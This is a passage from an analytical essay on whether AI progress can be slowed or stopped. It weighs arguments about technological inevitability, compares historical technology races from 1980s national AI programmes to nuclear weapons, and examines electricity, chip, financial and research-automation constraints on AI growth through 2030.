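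Simultaneous invention is good evidence that inventors are replaceable. If one AI laboratory closed, another would very likely find the same methods. But Hall and Héroult both lived in countries that let them work and would buy their aluminium, so their simultaneous invention is poor evidence that governments are replaceable. The GPT-4 example has a similar limit, because it suggests that developers quickly use whatever compute they can get but have to wait for it, and a few companies and governments decide how many chips the world makes.

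### Could people take another path?

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, also point to societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been separated from the Spanish for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. The founders infer from such parallels that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

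In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never built carts. The Incas loaded goods onto llamas and used no wheels. Drago also mentions an ancient Greek computer for tracking the heavens, which nobody matched until at least the 14th century. A determinist can answer that Mexico City is full of cars today, but Drago objects that a theory is unfalsifiable if its defenders can always ask for more time.

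Drago is right that these cases refute a fixed order and form. They do less damage to Dafoe's theory. The Aztecs could do without carts for centuries partly because no neighbour had them, and they lost that freedom once they met the Spanish. (Smallpox and the Aztecs' local enemies did far more to defeat them than wheels did.)

The Mechanize founders accept that countries can restrict a technology with good substitutes, such as nuclear power, but say the real test is a technology with unique advantages, such as nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but argue that it would take many decades to give anyone an advantage, so one generation without it is weak evidence against their view. They also concede that delay may be possible. That leaves the much narrower claim that nobody can permanently forgo a technology that offers quick and overwhelming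 advantages. Even a 30-year halt in AI progress wouldn't disprove this claim, because they could still call it a delay.

Drago's best example of steering is renewable energy. Solar and wind power could not compete with fossil fuels at first, but governments subsidised them until they could. Barnett and colleagues treat the existence of substitutes as a fact about a technology, but in this case people deliberately created the substitute. The Apollo programme likewise put people on the Moon well before any market would have paid for it. Drago calls this kind of steering differential technological development, or speeding up some technologies relative to others, and wants developers to use it to favour AI that helps people work over AI that replaces them.

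This would change what kind of AI the world gets, and perhaps who benefits, but it wouldn't stop AI from improving. Drago wants transformative AI too. His argument gives us reason to doubt that AI will follow one particular path, but little reason to doubt that it will keep improving.

Drago also suggests that people who really thought automation was inevitable wouldn't bother to work for it, and notes that Mechanize is hiring. But Mechanize's founders aren't contradicting themselves, because they want automation sooner and say they can speed it up. Like them, Drago has a commercial interest in the debate, having co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI for individual users.

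The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas has collected many more examples of societies that took unusual technical paths. *No True Scotland* mentions Cahokia, a powerful hierarchical society in North America that had no writing, and the stick charts that Pacific islanders used for navigation. Maas defends such cases against the objection that premodern societies don't count. The most serious version of this objection, which Heilbroner adopted in later work, is that capitalism and the Industrial Revolution made the course of technology more predictable than it was in ancient China or Rome. Maas answers that scholars still disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution, with candidates including coal, population, printing and a culture of improvement, so nobody can say which earlier technologies were dead ends.

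That is a fair reason to consider the evidence, but how much weight it deserves is a separate question. Maas accepts that we may learn more from recent societies. Washington and Beijing watch each other closely, whereas Cahokia had no such rival on another continent. His cases are more useful as evidence against the assumption that competition always favours the more advanced side. Several societies without central bureaucracies prospered beside empires, and the Sea Peoples overran better-equipped states around the end of the Bronze Age. Complicated supply chains made some empires more fragile, and dependence on chips from Taiwan might create a similar weakness today.

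Kulveit makes a different objection to the Mechanize essay. He grants that humanity is not a very coordinated agent today, but thinks it is becoming one. He also thinks a civilisation able to form intentions could choose among technologies. Past failures to coordinate don't prove that this is impossible, but the trend he describes would have to continue for some time before anyone could rely on it.

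### Why "eventually" says little about "when"

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Nick Bostrom makes the case for a technology's eventual arrival more carefully than Mechanize does. His technological completion conjecture is that if scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Superintelligence, if possible, would presumably be one of these capabilities.

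The conjecture could still be true if people neglected one line of research. Bostrom expects that they would reach the same capability by an indirect route, or that general advances would make the neglected route so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed". This is a problem for anyone who hopes to ban superintelligence permanently, because each generation of cheaper chips would make the ban harder to enforce. Bostrom allows that some possible technologies may be too difficult to develop with any amount of effort, and that people may never develop others even though they keep doing science. A ban that lasted forever would be an exception of the second kind.

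The conjecture has no deadline, so it is consistent with superintelligence arriving in 2030 or in 3030. Bostrom observes that it can be easier to predict where a traveller will be after five hours than after one, because we may know the destination without knowing the route. A forecast of AI progress over the next ten years is about the route, which the conjecture does not describe.

Some inventions spread only long after they first appear, because the manufacturing they need isn't available yet. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* points out that revolvers existed in the 1500s but became common only in the 19th century. The gap between Hero's steam toy and a steam industry was much longer.

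The formula for missed inventions also shows how much the date depends on effort. Suppose that, at today's level of effort, an average of five groups would independently make some breakthrough in AI within ten years. The chance that nobody makes it is e^(−5), or about 0.7%, so most people would call the breakthrough inevitable. If governments cut the effort by 90%, the average falls to 0.5 and the chance that nobody makes it in ten years rises to e^(−0.5), or about 61%. Over 100 years at the reduced level, the average is back to five and the chance of failure back to about 0.7%. The breakthrough is still nearly certain to come eventually, but it takes about ten times as long with the reduced effort.

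Real delays would probably be shorter than this, because computers would get cheaper in the meantime and researchers learn from each other. They could also be longer, if a breakthrough needs a single project too large for a tenth of the effort. The calculation also assumes that the breakthrough stays equally hard to find. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity is halving about every 13 years across the economy. If that applied to AI, researchers would have to double their effort every 13 years to keep making discoveries at the same rate. Bostrom's proviso requires only that effort doesn't cease, but maintaining today's pace of progress might require effort to keep growing.

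Fisher and Severini think disputes like this one rest more on rival readings of history than on technical facts. These readings differ on how far back a forecaster should look and whether progress tends to accelerate, hold steady or stall. They give examples of forecasts that went badly wrong in both directions. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis, who thinks growth usually levels off, fitted a curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92% and still rising.

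Their argument is strongest against people who are certain of superintelligence or of steady exponential growth. It matters much less for the prediction that AI will make some further progress. Engineers can predict that next year's models will improve on this year's by looking at the chips on order and the results of the last increase in compute, without a theory of history. Longer-range forecasts depend more on which part of the past the forecaster expects the future to resemble.

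In *Are Technologies Inevitable?* (2022), Clancy reviews research on innovation and asks whether people would invent the same things if human history were rerun. He suspects that the major technologies would appear sooner or later, but thinks policy can probably have a big effect on their timing, order and details. The evidence supports roughly the same view of AI. Governments are also arguing mostly about timing and order. Bostrom notes that the effects of a new capability may depend on which other technologies exist by then and what laws are in place, so even someone sure that superintelligence is coming has reason to care whether it arrives in 2030 or 2080.

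## How did earlier technology races end?

Most earlier technology races ended within a few decades. Germany gave up on outbuilding the British navy, the United States stopped funding Moon landings soon after winning, and supersonic airliners lost too much money. The nuclear arms race slowed but never quite ended. In an earlier AI race, in the 1980s, progress stalled while governments were still funding the research. Races lasted longest where armed forces badly wanted the technology, which is a reason to expect the present AI race to last too. But several countries stopped without waiting for their rivals, and racing did not guarantee progress.

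### The AI race of the 1980s

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, which would understand speech, reason like people and explain their conclusions. Garvey (2020) says in *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race* that the project set off a global AI arms race that lasted more than a decade.

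Other governments took the plan seriously because MITI's previous big computing project had gone well. Between 1976 and 1980, MITI and five companies spent 72 billion yen on very densely packed chips, and by the end Japanese firms led the world in them, according to *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology* (Ray, 1993). But in that project Japanese firms were following the lead of American companies, whereas nobody had built a fifth-generation computer for them to copy.

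The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum helped present the Japanese project as a threat. He championed expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and he wanted to revive a field whose Pentagon funding had collapsed in the 1970s. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) describes how Feigenbaum praised the project in a keynote speech in Tokyo, then went home and toured computer science departments at his own expense to raise the alarm. In a 1983 book, he and Pamela McCorduck warned that America could become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society", although the Japanese plan included no commercial products.

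Ray cites a count of some 20 national programmes that followed Japan's announcement. These were the main competitors:

| Programme | Aim | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: Fifth Generation, from 1982 | A reasoning machine with 1,000 processors | 54 billion yen (about $417 million) | Machines with 256 processors by 1992, and little commercial interest |
| United States: Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | Machine intelligence, with military uses | An extra $1 billion | Much faster computers, but no machine intelligence |
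| Britain: Alvey, from 1983 | A more competitive computer industry | £350 million, including £200 million from the state | Closer links between companies and universities, but falling market share |
| European Community: ESPRIT, from 1984 | Joint research on chips, software and advanced computing | 1.5 billion ECU, half from the Community | Better know-how, but research often far from the market |

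*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the dollar figure for Japan. The budget for ESPRIT's first five years, which a British minister gave in Parliament (Hansard, 1984), is in ECU, a forerunner of the euro. At Garvey's conversions of $500 million for Alvey and $1.5 billion for ESPRIT, the four programmes cost about $3.4 billion in total. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent that much every day and a half in the third quarter of 2026. If prices have tripled since the programmes ran, the equivalent sum is four or five days of the companies' spending.

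Governments were reacting to each other. Treleaven says in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that Japan's plan prompted both Britain's Alvey programme and Europe's ESPRIT, while Garvey thinks the size of the American budget inspired ESPRIT's budget. Britain had considered working with Japan instead, but the academic Donald Michie reportedly said this would be like "cooperating with a vacuum cleaner".

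MITI had expected Japanese companies to match the state's money, but they only lent researchers, at the government's expense. By the mid-1980s other approaches to parallel computing looked more promising, but MITI felt bound to continue because it had promised the Finance Ministry a machine with 1,000 processors, according to a 1992 article in Nature that Ray cites. MITI's research plan also left out neural networks, the brain-inspired method behind today's leading AI models. The project's computer impressed American experts when they first saw it in 1989, though it was less ambitious than they had expected, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. At a 1992 exhibition, NEC left its logo off the equipment it had made for the project. That June the government offered the software for free, according to a New York Times article reproduced by Watkins in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.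 The project also trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands, according to the article.

The American programme had the opposite problem from Japan's, because its hardware did better than expected and its software did worse. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used the Japanese threat to win support in Congress, as Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, recount. It wanted machines that could see, hear, speak and think like a person. The plan relied on expert systems with 30,000 rules, according to a review of their book, *ARPA and SCI*. An earlier expert system, MYCIN, had taken 20 person-years to produce 475 rules. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take

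20 × 30,000 ÷ 475 ≈ 1,260 person-years.

A faster computer could apply the rules more quickly, but specialists still had to work out what the rules were, and large collections of rules became unmanageable. DARPA cut its AI funding in the late 1980s. A new office director restored it after Feigenbaum and other leading researchers convinced him that the field needed it to survive. By then the programme was turning into a supercomputing project.

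Strategic Computing still produced useful technology. In 1990 the American military used one of its programs, DART, to plan the move of an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. *ARPA and SCI* adds that DARPA's clumsy self-driving vehicles were direct ancestors of today's robot taxis. John Alic argues in *Computer technology*, another review of the book, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that calling the programme a failure would be misleading because complex technologies can take decades to mature. His argument is fair to the research, but DARPA didn't get the machine intelligence it had promised Congress.

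Alvey fell furthest short of its own goals. In an independent evaluation, Ray and colleagues found that every major indicator of British competitiveness in computing declined while the programme was running.

By the late 1980s, customers had found that expert systems didn't perform as promised, and AI went into a long slump. Governments kept competing. The Scientist's *Esprit Funds 2nd Phase of Work* reported that European ministers had approved a second phase of ESPRIT worth $2 billion, despite British opposition. Japan extended its project twice, and DARPA kept paying until 1993. AI stalled even though several rich governments, afraid of falling behind, were investing in it at the same time. This is good evidence against the premise that investment keeps producing progress.

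It is an imperfect test of that premise, because the budgets were small and much of the money went to chips and software engineering rather than AI. Computing also kept improving, as companies made faster chips to meet demand for better personal computers and, later, video games. Those chips eventually made large neural networks practical. That market probably contributed more to AI's recovery in the 2010s than any of the four programmes did.

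### Battleships

The naval race between Britain and Germany ended even though it had no finish line. Prasad and Welch note that Germany passed five laws between 1898 and 1912 to enlarge its fleet. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, whose speed and guns made all other battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. This reduced Britain's lead, and both countries built dreadnoughts as fast as they could. Winston Churchill joked that Britain compromised on eight ships after the Admiralty had demanded six and the economists had offered four.

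Britain's naval budget rose from a little over £30 million in 1906 to about £50 million in 1914. Germany struggled to keep up because it also needed a large army to face France and Russia. From 1912 it gave the army priority, and in 1913 its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, publicly accepted a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German ones. Germany accepted this ratio because of the cost of competing, after the two governments had failed to negotiate a limit. They still went to war in 1914.

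After the war, Britain, the United States and Japan began another round of warship building. In 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to limit their fleets and, with a few exceptions, to stop building battleships for ten years. Battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, so each navy could see roughly what the others were doing. The limits lasted until Japan withdrew in the mid-1930s. Naval technology kept improving, but partly in other directions, and in the Second World War aircraft carriers mattered more than battleships.

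### The Moon and the supersonic airliner

The United States and the Soviet Union raced to the Moon mainly for prestige. The American Apollo programme cost about $25 billion at the time, and in 1966 NASA received more than 4% of the federal budget. NASA's funding started to fall the next year, well before the first Moon landing in July 1969, because the government needed the money for the Vietnam War and social programmes. After the landing, NASA cancelled its last three planned Moon missions. By 1975 its share of the budget was below 1%. The Soviet Union's Moon rocket failed on all four of its test flights, and the Soviet government gave up on it in the mid-1970s.

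Nobody has walked on the Moon since December 1972. Satellites, which use much of the same technology, have improved greatly since then because armies, broadcasters and telephone companies had uses for them.

The race to build supersonic airliners is an even better example of a country stopping alone. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, the Soviet Union began work on the Tupolev Tu-144, and in 1963 President John F. Kennedy committed the United States to building a bigger and faster aircraft than either. Congress cancelled the American project in 1971, after the government had spent about $1 billion and when both rival aircraft were already flying. Supporters had warned that America would lose its leadership in aviation, but opponents objected to the cost, the noise and possible damage to the atmosphere.

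The opponents of supersonic airliners were right about the finances. Concorde cost well over £1 billion to develop, and only 14 entered airline service. The Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. Boeing, which would have built the American supersonic airliner, prospered by selling slower aircraft such as the 747. Air forces have continued to fly faster than sound, but airline passengers lost that option when Concorde retired in 2003.

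### Nuclear and biological weapons

Nuclear weapons come closest to a technology that states could not give up. The Brookings Institution estimated that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion (in 1996 dollars) on them between 1940 and 1996. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union restrained parts of the race. In 1963, after years of public alarm about radioactive fallout and after the Cuban missile crisis, they and Britain banned all nuclear tests except those underground. They left out underground tests because instruments could not reliably distinguish a small one from an earthquake, and the two superpowers couldn't agree on inspections.

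Later treaties limited nuclear missiles and bombers, which satellites could count. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 now, but that reduction came partly from the end of the Cold War. Meanwhile, missiles became more accurate and could carry several warheads each. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

The bomb also spread much less than people expected. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have it in the 1970s, but only nine do today. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them around 1990, as the threats it had built them against were fading. Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan and Libya abandoned their programmes, some under heavy American pressure. So powerful states were more successful at restraining others than at restraining themselves. If AI follows this pattern, the United States might persuade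 countries that depend on its chips to leave the race, and still find it very hard to stop racing China.

The ban on biological weapons is the standard cautionary example of an agreement that nobody can check. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought germs were unreliable weapons that added little to a nuclear arsenal. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned such weapons worldwide but didn't provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow didn't admit the leak until 1992.

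The case doesn't fully support either side of the argument about AI. The Soviet Union broke a treaty for two decades, which is what opponents of AI agreements fear. But the United States had stopped before there was any treaty, and the Soviet Union gained no decisive advantage by continuing.

### What kept races going?

The table compares the six technologies with today's AI on five conditions that might explain why some races persisted.

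| | Military usefulness | Commercial return | Cost | Visible danger | Could rivals check? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s AI | More promised than delivered | Some | Small | Low | No limits to check | AI stalled while funding continued |
| Dreadnoughts | High | None | Heavy | Low | Yes | Germany fell back; a treaty came later |
| Moon landings | Indirect | None | Heavy | Low | Yes | Landings ended in 1972 |
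| Supersonic airliners | Low | Losses | Heavy | Noise, mostly | Yes | The United States quit; service ended in 2003 |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | None | Heavy | Very high | Partly | The race slowed but never ended |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful | None | Moderate | High, but hidden | No | The United States quit; the Soviet Union cheated |
| AI in 2026 | High | Substantial | Enormous | Mostly predicted | Partly | |

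Military usefulness best distinguishes the technologies that countries gave up from those they kept. Countries gave up Moon landings and supersonic airliners without feeling less safe, but no nuclear superpower gave up the bomb. High costs ended races mainly when a government had something more urgent to buy, as Germany did in 1912. Visible danger led governments to accept limits but not to disarm. The ability to check on rivals mattered only when governments wanted an agreement, and then it strongly influenced the terms.

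AI's high military usefulness favours a long race. Arbel and Tokson note that Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Such drones don't need frontier AI, but frontier models can break into computer systems, which gives governments a much better reason to want them.

AI has a stronger commercial return than anything else in the table, because many people and companies already pay for it. The leaders' long-term profits are less certain. Arbel and Tokson point to signs that customers treat models as interchangeable and switch between them for cost and convenience. If so, competition could push prices down until investors question whether AI is worth funding. For now, though, revenue also makes a long race more likely.

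Cost looks like the most plausible reason for AI progress to halt. Four American companies are spending $720–740 billion in 2026, which is a little over 2% of the US economy and about three times NASA's share at its peak. Congress doesn't vote on this money, so a change of political mood can't end the spending the way it ended Apollo, but investors can lose patience faster than Congress does.

AI has not yet had an equivalent of radioactive fallout or the Cuban missile crisis. It has harmed people, but its worst dangers are still predictions, and governments have rarely accepted burdensome limits because of predictions alone. A serious accident could quickly make them more willing to accept such limits.

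Compliance with limits on AI would be harder to check than with limits on battleships, but easier than with limits on biological weapons. Satellite images can show large data centres, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

These conditions make the AI race look more durable than the race to the Moon, but more vulnerable to a loss of funding than the nuclear arms race.

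### Are these the right cases?

These cases are hand-picked, and different ones would give a different impression. Fighter aircraft or semiconductors would suggest that races never stop. Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips in the 1980s and later lost the lead to South Korean ones, and chips kept improving throughout. Adding chemical weapons would suggest the opposite, since by 2023 governments had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared under a treaty that does provide for inspections.

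Six technologies are also too few to separate the effects of the five conditions. Even if each condition were a simple yes or no, there would be 32 possible combinations, and the six cases can cover at most six of them. None of the six technologies combined great military value with large commercial revenue, as AI does. Using them to calculate how likely the AI race is to end would therefore be a mistake.

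Hand-picked cases can still refute a claim about what *always* happens, because one counterexample is enough. The United States withdrew from the race to build supersonic airliners while its rivals continued. Great powers can agree to limit an important weapon, as they did in the 1922 naval treaty. The national AI programmes of the 1980s show that running such programmes in parallel doesn't guarantee progress.

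People who think the AI race is unstoppable can fairly reply that the countries that stopped alone gave up something they thought they could do without. Airliners were not vital to American security, Nixon had nuclear weapons to fall back on, and South Africa no longer thought it needed its bombs. None of these cases involved a great power unilaterally giving up a technology that its leaders believed would decide who dominated the world. If leaders in Washington and Beijing come to believe that about AI, the nuclear case will be the most relevant.

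### Is AI different because it pays for itself?

Unlike Moon rockets and bombs, AI has a commercial market, so semiconductors are probably the better comparison. That market makes continued progress more likely, but revenue doesn't prevent a slump. Expert systems had paying customers in the 1980s, and *ARPA and SCI* cites a US Commerce Department estimate that the world market for AI systems was still worth about $900 million in 1994, in the middle of a slump. AI survived as a business but was nowhere near its original goal of machine intelligence. A similar disappointment today could leave companies selling existing models profitably but unable to pay for much better ones.

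AI may also differ from earlier technologies because it can speed up its own development. Chips are a partial precedent, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers. In the 1980s DARPA supported a service called MOSIS, which let researchers email in a chip design and get working chips back within about two months for a few hundred dollars. It handled 1,880 projects in 1989, its busiest year. Better design tools helped chips improve at a steady rate for decades, without giving any country a permanent lead. But people still did most of the thinking. If AI systems took over the research, progress could be much faster than it ever was in chips, and we can't estimate how much faster from earlier races.

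## What could slow AI while every government keeps racing?

Shortages of electricity, memory chips or money could slow AI considerably before 2030, even if no government wanted to slow down, though no single shortage looks likely to stop it. AI would probably stop improving only if funding collapsed while results disappointed, or if courts or governments deliberately halted it. AI also now does some AI research, which could offset part of any slowdown.

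### Why each step costs more

Developers improve AI models mainly by using more compute, finding better algorithms, gathering more data, and rewarding models when they succeed at practice tasks.

The effect of compute is the easiest to measure. A language model learns by predicting the next token in an enormous amount of text, and developers track its average error. Some of that error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to hundreds of training runs. It implies that if a developer divides compute *C* sensibly between a larger model and more text, the avoidable error is proportional to

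*C*^(−0.154).

Each halving of the avoidable error therefore requires multiplying compute by 2^(1/0.154), or about 90. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*, and their numbers imply a factor of about 50. On either estimate, more compute always helps, but the next improvement soon requires far more of it. Error is only a rough guide to usefulness, though, and a small reduction can bring a valuable new ability.

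Better algorithms let developers get the same result with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. Existing abilities therefore become cheaper to reproduce, even though developing new ones is getting more expensive.

The supply of data is harder to expand. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, and they expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Developers can also train models on text written by other models, which works best when a computer can check that text.

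Checking matters even more in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. This works well in mathematics and programming, where grading is reliable and takes few resources. But attempting a day-long task uses far more compute than attempting a short puzzle, and may still produce only one grade.

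*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, it would rise about 80-fold in five years, and even very rich companies couldn't fund that growth for long.

So far the spending has produced results. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the best models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove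 the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A computer can check success in both cases, so these results are better evidence of progress in mathematics and puzzles than in management or diplomacy.

### Electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the world's data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, double what they use now (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). The projection comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026), so it reflects the policies governments have announced rather than what AI companies would like to build.

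A doubling sounds fast, but AI computing capacity has been doubling every nine months, which would multiply it by about 100 in five years. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published earlier in 2026, expects AI-focused data centres to use only three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that leading AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. Together these would multiply AI compute by

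3 × 1.4⁵ ≈ 16,

which is four doublings in 60 months, or one every 15 months. If the IEA is right, electricity will slow the growth of compute substantially but leave it very fast by the standards of any other industry.

The IEA's forecast may be too cautious. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before. If their electricity use kept growing at that rate, compute could double about every 11 months. But the agency has barely changed its forecast since 2025, despite the investment boom, because equipment and grid connections have become harder to get.

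Grid connections are a particular problem because a company can put up a data centre faster than a utility can build a transmission line. PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in ‘new era’ for energy, says IEA* reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, are waiting for connections worldwide. The IEA thinks better control of existing lines and changes to regulation could free enough capacity for 1,200 to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects. It says annual spending on grids needs to rise by about half by 2030, to around $600 billion.

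AI's demand for electricity is concentrated in a few places, which makes it harder to meet. The IEA counts 93 large AI sites with a combined planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand (Morales 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). The Chinese news site Jiemian reported that in some of the main markets, planned data centres would need more power than the area's entire current peak demand. Developers won't build all of them, because some apply for grid connections in several places and build wherever they get one first.

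Some American developers are trying to avoid the queue by generating their own electricity from gas. Only about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. A site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in demand. Gas turbines are also scarce after orders rose 70% in 2025. The IEA expects on-site gas plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. That would help, but it is well short of what developers want for the 93 large sites.

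More efficient models may not reduce the pressure much. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, and a simple text query now typically uses very little. But video generation and work by AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request. People also find more uses for AI as it becomes cheaper.

A shortage of electricity is mainly an American problem, while China is shorter of chips, so each country could run into a different limit even while racing as hard as it can.

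### Memory and packaging

Manufacturers mount each AI processor and its high-bandwidth memory on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. Both the memory and the packaging are in short supply, and the IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists memory chips and chip packaging alongside gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines as bottlenecks that can delay data centres for years. These delays mostly overlap. If a company has to wait two years for memory and four for a grid connection, it waits about four years, not six. Ending the memory shortage would do little for a company still waiting for electricity, but it would help one whose building has a grid connection and no servers.

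The equipment is also changing quickly. The power AI servers use in a given space rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects another fourfold rise by 2027. One refrigerator-sized rack could then draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Suppliers have to redesign transformers and cooling while trying to produce more of both, and some of the materials they need come mainly from China.

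Shortages like these tend to ease because manufacturers respond to high prices by building more factories, which is why the IEA sees room for faster growth after 2030. But memory makers have lost a lot of money in past slumps, and they have good reason to worry that AI companies will cancel their orders just as new factories open. Suppliers' doubts about future demand can slow AI even while AI companies remain confident.

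### Money

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total includes data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some commitments unrelated to AI. It equals about four years of spending by the four largest companies at their 2026 rate.

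These commitments have grown quickly. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* cites an earlier Bloomberg count for four companies, in which Alphabet alone had about $900 billion, roughly nine times as much as a year before. In August, Morgan Stanley counted about $3 trillion of commitments that seven companies, including Nvidia, keep off their balance sheets. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) adds that the companies had another $770 billion of debt and leases on their balance sheets. The counts cover different companies and obligations but overlap heavily, so adding them together would count many of the same obligations twice.

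The build-out has pushed several of these companies into negative free cash flow, meaning that they invest more cash than their businesses bring in. The Next Web named Alphabet and Amazon when it reported the earlier count, and Alphabet and Meta in October. A company in this position can still be profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over many years, but it has to borrow, sell shares or use its savings to keep building. The IEA concludes that the pace of construction now depends on investor sentiment.

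Oracle is the most exposed of the five. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that its capital spending had reached 174% of the cash its operations produced, and that its credit rating was one notch above junk. If nobody would lend to Oracle or buy its shares, and it had no savings, it would have to cut its capital spending by

1 − 1/1.74 ≈ 43%

to live on its own cash. That would be a severe cut but would still leave it building. Companies whose cash flow turned negative only recently, such as Alphabet, could probably manage with smaller cuts. Young AI companies with large losses would suffer more, because they rely on investors to pay for both their chips and their staff.

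Investors have reason to be nervous. If everything the four largest companies bought in 2026 wore out in five years and had to earn a 10% annual return, it would need to bring in about $190 billion a year after running costs, and that covers only one year's purchases. Buildings last longer, which lowers the figure, but chips may become uncompetitive sooner. When analysts asked Zuckerberg in April about the return on Meta's spending, he called it "a very technical question". Still, the bet isn't absurd, since the leading model providers reported that their revenue had grown fivefold in a year.

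A crash would not destroy what companies had already built. After the telecoms crash of 2001, new owners bought bankrupt firms' fibre-optic cables cheaply and used them for years. AI chips would sell too, but they go out of date much faster than cables, so the benefit would not last as long.

### Would governments pay instead?

A government that thinks AI will decide its security has a reason to step in after a crash. The United States has done so for other industries. In October 2008, Congress authorised $700 billion to rescue the financial system. But the four largest companies are spending about that much on buildings and equipment in 2026 alone, and Congress would have to find a similar sum every year to maintain the pace. Replacing even half of one year's spending would take about 130 times what the White House requested for AI research in fiscal 2026.

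In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee some of the industry's borrowing, then quickly withdrew the suggestion. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, responded that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", because other companies would replace any that failed. Officials often rule out bailouts before a crisis and change their minds during one. If that happened with AI, Washington could still follow part of Sacks's reasoning and let weaker companies fail, while protecting chip factories, military suppliers and one or two leading laboratories. That would preserve American expertise without the government paying for ever larger training runs.

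China could replace private money more easily, because its companies spend much less and the state controls the largest banks. Even so, replacing half of what 13 listed Chinese companies expect to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026 would take 466 billion yuan, more than the entire third phase of the national chip fund. Governments would most likely keep AI research going through a crash, as several did in the 1980s, but struggle to maintain today's pace.

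### Can AI speed up AI research?

If AI could do most AI research, developers could make up for scarce chips by using them better. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

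*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. Gear Live (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it and judged whether it had succeeded, and that most of the evidence was about spending and the volume of work. Agents, like people, can produce a lot of research that turns out to be useless.

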